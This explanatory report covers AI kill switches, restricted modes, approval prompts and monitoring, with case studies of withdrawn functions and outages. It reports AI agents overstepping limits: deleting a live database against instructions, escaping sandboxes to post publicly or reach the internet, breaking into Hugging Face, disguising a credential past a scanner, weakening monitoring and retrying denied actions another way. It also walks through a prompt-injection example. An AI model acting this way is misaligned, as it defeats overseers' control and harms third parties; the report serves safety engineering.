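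**File access and email.** Reading is safer than writing, but it can still expose private information. OpenAI advises administrators that for people in Lockdown Mode, reading from a trusted app is a medium risk, and writing is a high risk if they can't be sure who will see the result. A note in a private calendar and a comment on a public page are both writes, but an attacker can read only the comment. The supervised column therefore allows edits to the user's own documents but requires approval for each email. Edits in a shared folder should also require approval.

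Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged. Advice mode turns it off in case outsiders have planted notes in it. The separate stores for users' restrictions and for safety summaries stay on in both modes. Supervised mode can keep reading notes, since remembering colleagues' names makes the assistant more useful to a user who has to approve its emails.

There may be nobody to supervise a scheduled task when it starts. A fixed program can send a reminder without calling the model, so the Lisbon traveller would get a message on 11 May telling him to check in himself.

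### Do people read what they approve?

Supervised mode still relies on the user to check each email. Anthropic originally reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans, so they do object in some situations, though some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than safety.

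In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

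The study also supported a change to Anthropic's product. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. In auto mode, a classifier (a second model that judges whether an action is safe) replaces most approval prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

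In a smaller study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people did better but still made many mistakes. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

| The prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
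| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users, who may go weeks without seeing an unsafe request.

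One of the paper's examples shows why the history matters. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so an approval prompt that shows only the email gives the user no reason to refuse. In supervised mode, the prompt should show where an attachment came from and repeat the user's restriction next to it.

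Many people avoid permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt left the effect unclear, for example by showing only the name of a program that could do anything. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

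A restricted mode has to suspend saved approvals, and it could do so the way auto mode does. Auto mode ignores any saved rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code but leaves the settings file unchanged, so the rule applies again when the user switches to another mode.

### What this means for modes that rely on approval

The test results strengthen the earlier case against asking before every action. At 6 tool calls a minute, a user would reach the 50th prompt in just over eight minutes. By their 50th prompt, Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands. Spending 33 seconds reviewing each request would add about two and a half hours to a 45-minute run. If the product normally uses a classifier, replacing it with prompts could make the product less safe. The provider should keep the classifier running in supervised mode, unless the classifier has the same fault.

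Payments are off in supervised mode for the same reason. Suppose a fault causes the assistant to send 1,000 users one fraudulent payment request each, for £300. If the users caught 13.6% of the requests, as Anthropic's testers did with theirs, they would lose about £259,000. At the rate of the best group in Hossain and colleagues' study, they would lose about £73,000. People may well be more careful with their own money than with a test command, but with payments off they would lose nothing.

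Edits that the user can undo don't need an approval prompt. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This suggests that many of them still watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. A user who steps in late can restore an earlier version of a document but can't take back a sent email.

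That leaves a few approvals per task, and five careful decisions take less than three minutes. A task that needs more than five emails should stop so the user can finish it.

A refusal also has to stop the agent from trying the same thing another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. Claude Code limits this in auto mode by returning to manual approvals after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If a user refuses to let the agent send an email in supervised mode, the product should turn off sending for the rest of the task. Otherwise the agent may keep making slightly different requests until the user approves one just to get the job done.

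## What happened when AI companies withdrew functions and kept the rest running?

The two restricted modes in the previous section are invented, but AI companies have withdrawn real functions while keeping the rest of a product or research programme running. In a few cases, the public could use the withdrawn functions. Most of the 2026 cases involved research models and tests inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers' products kept working.

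### Browsing in ChatGPT and a chat-only mode at Replit

OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a test version of web browsing in May 2023 and turned it off on 3 July. If a user asked for the full text of a web page, ChatGPT sometimes supplied it, which could get round a publisher's paywall. Ordinary chat kept working but could no longer look things up on the web. Browsing returned on 27 September, 86 days later, with a change that let website owners opt out of visits from ChatGPT's browser.

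This is the closest public example of what a function switch should do, but it was an easy case. At that time, the browsing feature mostly read pages, so turning it off left no unfinished purchases to resolve, and users got answers based on older information instead. OpenAI did not say how long it had known about the fault, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a provider can turn off a dangerous function.

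Replit sells an agent that builds and runs web applications. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with it and told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. He also said it was working on a planning and chat mode in which the agent could not change the user's code.

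Replit kept the agent on for everyone and withdrew no functions. Its new chat-only mode protects only the users who choose it. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the context window, so the agent could still act against it. The chat-only mode fixes that weakness because an agent without editing tools cannot make the change. The separate databases probably protect more people, since they also work for users who never open the new mode.

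### Why did Anthropic retire Dispatch?

As Gioino (2026) describes it in *I used Claude’s new Dispatch feature for a month*, Dispatch turned a phone into a remote control for Claude on the user's desktop. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it launched on 17 March for Pro and Max subscribers. Six days later Anthropic added computer use, so Claude could operate the desktop while the user was away.

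*ThisBash Escape*, Weizman's post for the security company Forever, describes a flaw he reported to Anthropic on 14 May. A malicious browser extension that could control the claude.ai website could also send orders to Claude on the desktop as though they came from the user, even on a different computer signed in to the same account, such as a work laptop. In the demonstration, the extension clicked the "Allow" buttons itself, so the approval prompts gave no protection. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October.

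Despite that sequence, the other evidence suggests that Anthropic did not withdraw the function for safety reasons. The target date was 170 days after the report, and Weizman says the flaw remained exploitable until the retirement. A provider that considered the flaw an emergency would have turned the function off in May. Weizman also says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, are open to the same attack, and Anthropic has kept both.

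Meanwhile, Anthropic was offering other ways to do much of what Dispatch did. It brought Cowork to the web and to phones on 7 July, and on 16 September it began making all of Cowork's functions available from any conversation. By the autumn, a separate remote control had become largely redundant. Anthropic therefore most likely withdrew Dispatch because newer features had replaced it, although the flaw may have contributed to the decision. Neither Weizman's post nor the release notes up to 12 November include a reason.

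It is also unclear whether Dispatch was retired on time. Weizman's post is dated 4 November but describes the retirement as still to come. A company that wanted protection sooner may not have been able to turn off Dispatch alone, since the two administrator guides described earlier disagree about whether it had its own switch. Turning off Cowork altogether would probably have worked, but the company would have lost Cowork's other functions.

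### A whole model withdrawn from the public

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US government export directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 within three days of its launch. Anthropic had to take it and the related Claude Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026, and restored both on 1 July.

The suspension lasted 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could keep their agents, memory and schedules if they accepted a less capable model. Anthropic also launched a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, the day before Fable 5 returned. Withdrawing the model while keeping the functions is the reverse of what a function switch does, but it made sense because the order applied to the model itself.

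### OpenAI's long-running research model

The remaining cases are internal. In the first, OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model that it had built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, explains the reasons for the pause.

In one test, the model competed in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

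OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and pausing the model could not undo that. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In another test, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner and openly described what it was doing. Pausing the whole model made sense because removing one tool would probably not have been enough for a model that kept looking for other routes.

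Before restoring access, OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs, and gave staff a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. If the monitor detects a possible problem, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

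To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low severity. That rating may partly reflect luck, because one missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, and the command timed out before it ran.

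Limited access resumed several weeks before the post appeared, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards since. The post does not give the pause's start date or length.

### The halt after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the test runs that day. The next day, it connected the activity to the break-in.

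There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and OpenAI resumed the tests. But OpenAI had not understood how the agents were using the service, so the first fix failed. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the same day as the rebuild.

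The second halt was much wider. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It disclosed this a month later, on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Because the halt depended on what a run could do and excluded runs that only produced text, it is the nearest internal equivalent of switching off agentic functions.

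However, OpenAI stopped the runs that had these tools rather than removing the tools and letting the runs continue, as a restricted mode would. The difference matters more in a product, where the user can still chat without the tools, than in research, where a run without its tools may produce nothing useful.

OpenAI restored functions in stages. It brought code execution back fairly quickly through a more limited and secure route. Staff then decided whether each kind of work could resume, and some kinds needed changes beyond the new controls. OpenAI also quarantined the model that had driven the incident.

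OpenAI extended the restrictions in August because of a second concern. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August some training and testing met them, but the company still had to move a significant amount to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

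OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect the functions or availability of its customer-facing products, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that work on those products continued.

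### The 30-minute rule

The August announcement also set out a rule for stopping research runs. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the run unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

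The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Without it, a reviewer who sees an ambiguous log may wait for more evidence while the agent keeps working. With it, the reviewer can stop an expensive run without first proving that something is wrong.

The two limits together allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents that each make 6 tool calls a minute would make 3.6 million calls in that hour. If one call in 10,000 does harm, that is 360 harmful calls. OpenAI wrote the rule for research, and a provider whose agents send emails and spend money for customers would need shorter limits.

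The monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also required it whenever Astra uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

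### 20 September: the rule in practice

A month after OpenAI published the rule, an agent in one of its training runs reached a public chatbot and asked it for help with a research question. The run was meant to have no access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report at length, gives the sequence after that:

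1. The monitoring system raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it.
2. The run should have stopped automatically but carried on.
3. This led to confusion about whether staff should have stopped it.
4. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

The alert was genuine, so nobody could have shown it to be false. If it had the highest priority, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes. The run continued for about two and a half hours, five times as long as the rule allows.

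The 30-minute limit itself was probably not the problem. The rule requires people to pause a run, but the company also had software that should have done so. When the software did nothing, staff may have been confused because they assumed that it had already acted or that the alert did not call for a stop.

OpenAI could reduce this risk by enforcing the limit in software. An alert would start a 30-minute countdown, and the system would pause the run at zero unless a reviewer had marked the alarm as false, so the run would also pause if reviewers were confused. This works like the expiring permissions described earlier. It still depends on an automatic stop, and one failed on 20 September, so a person should also confirm that the run has ended.

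Pausing immediately would let false alarms interrupt more training. OpenAI has not published how often its alerts are false, so it is hard to say whether 30 minutes is the right limit. An immediate pause would clearly be worthwhile if one alert in two were genuine, but if only one in 1,000 were, staff might start marking alarms as false without reading them.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model pauses the model and then requests a review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar process, adopted in August for hacking tests, in which a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. With either design, a slow or confused reviewer wastes some computing time, but the agent cannot do more during the delay.

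The incident on 20 September did little harm. The agent sent the chatbot fewer than two dozen questions, and OpenAI, quoted by Business Standard, called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. It mattered to OpenAI because it was the first since the security work that followed the Hugging Face break-in. One run is not enough to tell how often the rule fails.

### How the September pause ended

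OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to get an answer. OpenAI justified the wider pause by arguing that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the first assumption, and other runs depended on the same network controls.

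The company decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI red-teamed its research systems by having teams of AI agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. Closing only the original gap would have left other routes open. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

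Training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The 11 days appear to start from the incident, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter.

OpenAI resumed the training without restoring live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an offline environment in which the models search and read stored web pages. Mehrotra (2026), in *OpenAI is locking its most advanced AI models offline*, calls it a simulated internet. Like ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode, it uses saved pages. It is a good example of a fallback because the agents can still practise finding information without contacting anyone outside.

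Saved web pages lose some of the realism of live sites. A saved airline page can show a fare but cannot accept a booking, so OpenAI has to build a working imitation if it wants an agent to practise buying a ticket. The imitation will also lack some of a real site's errors and delays, which might make the agent less reliable on real sites.

OpenAI will keep this training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. Under this wording, the company decides which safeguards are enough. A stricter condition would name a test, such as a set number of escape attempts with no successes, and someone outside the company to check the result.

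Outside checks were still incomplete when OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

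OpenAI still expanded its products during the pause, adding the hosted browser described earlier to its Agents API on 29 September, two days before its own research models resumed training. Pausing one while expanding the other is not necessarily contradictory, because a product and a training run can have different models, safeguards and network controls. But it means the September pause is not an example of a company switching off agents for its customers.

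### Anthropic's tests

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations, which measure hacking ability. It found some in which Claude may have accessed the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later removed live internet access from its internal evaluations more generally.

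The models in these tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds for customers. The test systems were separate from customer data, which made it easier to stop everything at once without affecting the public.

By the end of August, Anthropic had allowed outside partners to resume cyber evaluations under new rules. By default, the tests run in a sandbox with no internet access and can connect only to the model. The partners must keep the access keys outside the sandbox so the model's code cannot read them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, but they do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

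The October decision covered more than hacking tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions in both tests and internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

A test that submits a real form can affect someone who never agreed to take part. If the form requests a restaurant table, for example, the restaurant may turn away a real customer. Anthropic could test the same skill without that risk on a copy of the restaurant's website.

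The July measure applied to one category of test, but agents in other categories could also use the live web. Anthropic defined the October measure by function, so it did not have to predict which tests would go wrong next. The measure covers the company's evaluations but not the web functions in its products. On 21 October, Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent.

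### What the cases have in common

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both began halting tests on the day they recognised signs of a serious problem. Most of the delay came before that recognition. OpenAI's agents had already been active on Hugging Face's servers for eight days, and Anthropic's earliest incidents were about three months old. On 20 September, the long delay came after a person had seen the alert. Faster flag software would have made little difference in any of these cases.

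Functions also tended to come back in a narrower form. ChatGPT's browser had to stay off websites whose owners wanted to keep it out, OpenAI's long-running model returned with a monitor that could pause it, and training resumed without the live internet. The one clear counterexample is the quick return to testing in early July, which had lasted less than a day when the agents regained internet access.

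The internal cases are much less informative about fallbacks. OpenAI could stop a training run without having to tell thousands of travellers which bookings had gone through or offer them another way to finish. Only the browsing case involved turning off a public function while keeping chat, and that function mostly read web pages.

| Case | Trigger | What went off | What stayed on | Delay | Way back |
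|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT browsing, 2023 (public) | It could reproduce the full text of web pages | Browsing | Chat | Not disclosed | Returned after 86 days with controls for websites |
| Replit, 2025 (public) | An agent deleted a live database | Nothing, but Replit announced an optional chat-only mode | The agent | Announcement within days | None needed |
| Claude Dispatch, 2026 (public) | Probably replacement by newer features | Remote control of the desktop through Dispatch | Similar features | 170 days from the flaw report to the target date | Permanent retirement |
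| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 (public contrast case) | US export directive | Both models | Other Claude models | Three days after Fable 5's launch | Returned after 19 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 (internal) | It got round its sandbox | Staff access to the model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Limited access with a new monitor |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 (internal) | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Research runs with code execution or internet tools | Customer products | Eight days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers | Case by case, under stricter controls |
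| OpenAI, September 2026 (internal) | An agent reached a public chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Customer products | About 2.5 hours from human acknowledgement to stopping the first run | Resumed on 1 October without live internet |
| Anthropic's tests, July and October 2026 (internal) | Claude may have reached the internet, and later submitted real forms | Cyber evaluations, then live web access in internal evaluations | Customer products | In July, the same day as discovery but about three months after the first incident | Cyber evaluations resumed by the end of August, offline by default. Live web access was still off on 11 October |

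## Why do kill switches fail, and how can they be tested?

A kill switch can fail even after everyone has agreed to use it, as OpenAI's automatic stop did on 20 September. Some of the most detailed public accounts of such failures come from stock trading and web infrastructure, where companies have published timings to the minute. The same faults could easily occur in an AI product.

### Knight Capital: an old flag with a new meaning

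Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it traded by mistake for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a reused flag.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In July 2012 the company added code for a new trading programme and reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

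Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. That function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once an order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 orders, about 19,000 per order.

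Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

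Engineers then tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused Power Peg to start on those as well. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, on top of the trading loss (SEC, 2013).

This case shows why engineers should never give an old flag a new meaning. Suppose an AI company once used a flag called "assistant_plus" for an experimental agent that sent email without asking, and now reuses it for a harmless summary panel. Turning on the flag would start the email agent on any server that still had the old code. If the panel's flag had a new name, that server would find no matching function and do nothing. Engineers should also delete the old code from every server, and turn the flag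 off before they reinstall an earlier version of the program.

### Google Cloud: new code without a flag

On 12 June 2025, a fault in one Google program disrupted Gmail, Google Docs and dozens of cloud products, including the API for Gemini models. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose checkout system depended on Google, reproduces Google's full incident report.

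Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google had added code for extra quota checks, one region at a time. This gradual rollout revealed no problem because the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields triggered the new code. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

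The code behind the Google Cloud incident had a "red button" to turn it off. Google found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready to roll out after about 25, and finished the rollout within 40. It spent most of that time preparing and distributing a switch that already existed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) notes that the code had no feature flag, although red buttons are usually built on flags.

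Google says a flag would have let it enable the code gradually, starting with internal projects, and catch the fault before it affected customers. It promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. An AI provider should do the same with new agentic functions. The gradual rollout also has to include unusual cases, since two weeks of ordinary traffic did not reveal Google's fault. A new email tool, for example, needs tests with a blank address, a missing attachment and a mail server that refuses the message.

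Turning off the faulty code did not immediately restore the service everywhere. In Google's us-central1 region, the servers restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed, so recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Google had to limit how many servers restarted at once. An AI provider that resumes thousands of paused agents could cause a similar overload, and should restart them in small groups.

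The outage also took down the system Google uses to tell customers about outages, so Google's first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. A provider's emergency switch and status page should therefore work when the main product is down.

Adding flags also creates some risk. About three weeks earlier, a configuration change at Google had accidentally turned off a feature flag, causing problems that lasted 8 hours 42 minutes (Google Cloud, 2025). For a dangerous AI function, accidentally turning the flag back on would be worse. The provider should set an alert for any change to a safety flag, including routine changes.

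### Cloudflare: a kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare's servers pass traffic between websites and their visitors and block attacks. On 5 December 2025, the company was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, but turning it off caused an outage for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

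Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The testing tool used a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare had used its kill switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. It followed its written procedure on the day, and the software skipped the rule as intended. Because of a bug that had been in the code for many years, a later part of the program then tried to read the skipped rule's result, which didn't exist. The program failed, and visitors got an error page.

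The change reached the whole network within a minute, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident two minutes later. Engineers reversed the change 21 minutes after that, and the reversal took one minute to spread. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that the damage came from a system designed to improve reliability.

The lesson from this outage is to test turning off every kind of function a switch can disable, along with the code that runs afterwards. In an AI product, one component might search the web and another might add links to the sources. If the second component fails when there are no search results, turning off search will break answers that the model could have given from its own knowledge. Testing the switch on web search also does little to show whether it will work on a background task, which returns no immediate result,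 or a sub-agent, which may still be running.

A safety component has already caused a similar problem in AI services. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter caused errors for customers using any Gemini model through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. The disruption lasted 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). All the models depended on the filter, so its failure affected even simple requests. A provider can reduce this risk by running its checks on tool calls separately, so that a fault in those checks does not stop answers that need no tools.

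### Different functions with the same effect

Turning off one agentic function may leave another that can do the same thing. For example, code execution with network access can replace a disabled browser or email tool. An operator therefore needs to identify the effect that has to stop, then find every function that can produce it.

| Effect | Functions to check |
|---|---|
| Contacting an outside website | Browser, live web search, code with network access, connected apps |
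| Sending a message | Email, calendar invitations, comments on shared documents, browser |
| Spending money | Payment tool, connected shops, browser |
| Changing or deleting files | File tool, code execution, connected storage, computer use |

This list goes out of date whenever the product changes. Suppose a provider tests its "no messages" switch in March and adds a calendar tool in April. The tool sends invitations by email, but the switch does not cover it because nobody thought of it as a messaging tool.

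A restricted mode should therefore list the tools that stay on and refuse all others. The calendar tool would be unavailable in that mode until someone reviewed it. The provider could also require each team to record a tool's effects before launch, though people will sometimes miss an effect. Tests should check the result at the destination. For example, engineers can turn messages off, give a test agent tasks that would normally involve contacting someone, and check whether anything arrives in the test mailbox.

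### The limits of a provider's reach

A kill switch in the ChatGPT or Claude app may not affect other products that use the same model. Which products it affects depends on who runs the orchestrator and the tools.

| Where the agent runs | What the model's provider can turn off |
|---|---|
| The provider's own app | Individual functions, schedules and memory |
| The provider's hosted agent service | Individual functions and sessions |
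| A customer's software that calls the model through a programming interface | The provider's built-in tools, or access to the model |
| A downloaded model on someone else's machine | Nothing |

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a provider's model but runs the orchestrator and booking tools itself. If the provider turns off bookings in its own app, the travel company's agent keeps making them. The provider could cut off the company's access to the model, but this would also stop the agent's plain chat and might leave customers with partly booked trips. The travel company needs its own switch for bookings, and the provider needs an up-to-date emergency contact at the company.

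A switch in a shared service can affect more products, including some the operator may not have considered. The February fault in Google's safety filter also disrupted Dialogflow CX and Agent Assist, two customer-service products that rely on Gemini. Before using such a switch, an operator needs a list of the products that depend on the service.

The provider of a downloaded model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, can publish a warning or a corrected version but cannot make anyone install the new version. The owner of the machine has to turn off the agent.

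A kill switch may also fail if the provider's own agents work on the system that contains it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its internal agents had weakened monitoring. Agents should therefore have no write access to the switches, the rules that enforce them or the logs that show whether they worked. An agent can still suggest a change for a person to review and make.

### Why 12 flags are too many to test in every combination

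An assistant with 12 independent on-off flags has 4,096 (2^12) possible states. If testing each state takes 10 minutes, testing them all takes more than 28 days without a break. A thirteenth flag doubles the time. If each of the 12 flags has three values (on, ask first and off), there are 531,441 states, and testing them all would take about ten years.

Engineers need only seven well-chosen tests to try every combination of values for any two of the 12 on-off flags. These tests would find, for example, a fault that occurs whenever search is off and memory is on. However, any three flags have eight combinations, so seven tests must miss at least one. Cloudflare's outage depended on three conditions: an older version of its software, a particular set of firewall rules, and a kill switch applied to an "execute" rule.

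A provider can avoid most of the problem by limiting what operators may choose in an emergency. The assistant's three main states are normal operation and the supervised and advice modes described earlier. Operators may also need to turn off a single function, which adds 12 more states. Testing all 15 takes two and a half hours. The engineers should also test the six changes between the three main states, since a change can happen while an agent is halfway through a task.

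Changing 12 flags separately can still create an untested combination for a few seconds, because a server may receive seven new values before the other five. It is safer to send only the mode's name and have every server look up the settings in a stored table. The message should also include the table's version number. A server whose table is out of date, as the code on Knight's eighth server was, should refuse all agentic functions until it has the right version.

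Other settings can still interfere with the restricted mode. A user may have saved an approval, or an experiment may have given 5% of users a different browser tool. The restricted mode has to override both, and the tests should include accounts with such settings.

### How Meta tests switches before it needs them

Meta's Defcon system turns off less important features when Facebook, Instagram or Messenger is close to running out of computing capacity. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes more than three years of using it. Meta calls the switches "knobs" and can change them while the software is running. They are feature flags in this report's sense, although the paper uses that term only for settings that need a restart.

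One knob stops a model from ranking the comments under a post, so the comments appear in chronological order, which takes less computing power. Some products have hundreds of knobs, too many to choose from during an emergency. Meta therefore groups them into levels that aim to reduce a product's load by 5%, 10% or 20%. The smallest reduction is for events such as New Year's Eve, and the largest is for rare emergencies such as a global outage.

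On 27 October 2022, demand for Facebook rose unexpectedly at about 5:00 Pacific time, just as the site approached its daily peak. Operators activated the 5% level at about 6:35 and the 10% level at about 7:15, when demand was still rising. They restored the features at about 8:00, and the site avoided an outage. Having several prepared levels let them start with the one users would notice least.

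Meta tests the knobs on live products. In small tests, it turns features off for some users and compares them with a control group. Each group is as large as the statistical analysis requires, from 0.01% of users for the strongest level to 0.5% for the mildest. Some shared services are difficult to test user by user, so Meta tests those weekly on a few servers for 5 to 15 minutes. Every quarter, it runs a larger test on all users of a service. It also tests several products together, since they share services and may all need to reduce their load in the same emergency.

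The larger tests reveal effects that small ones cannot. Turning off features in one product sometimes reduced the load on another, because the two exchange requests. Users noticed the changes and submitted more problem reports than usual. In one product's test of the strongest level, time spent in the app fell by 11%. Meta accepts this loss because an outage would be much worse.

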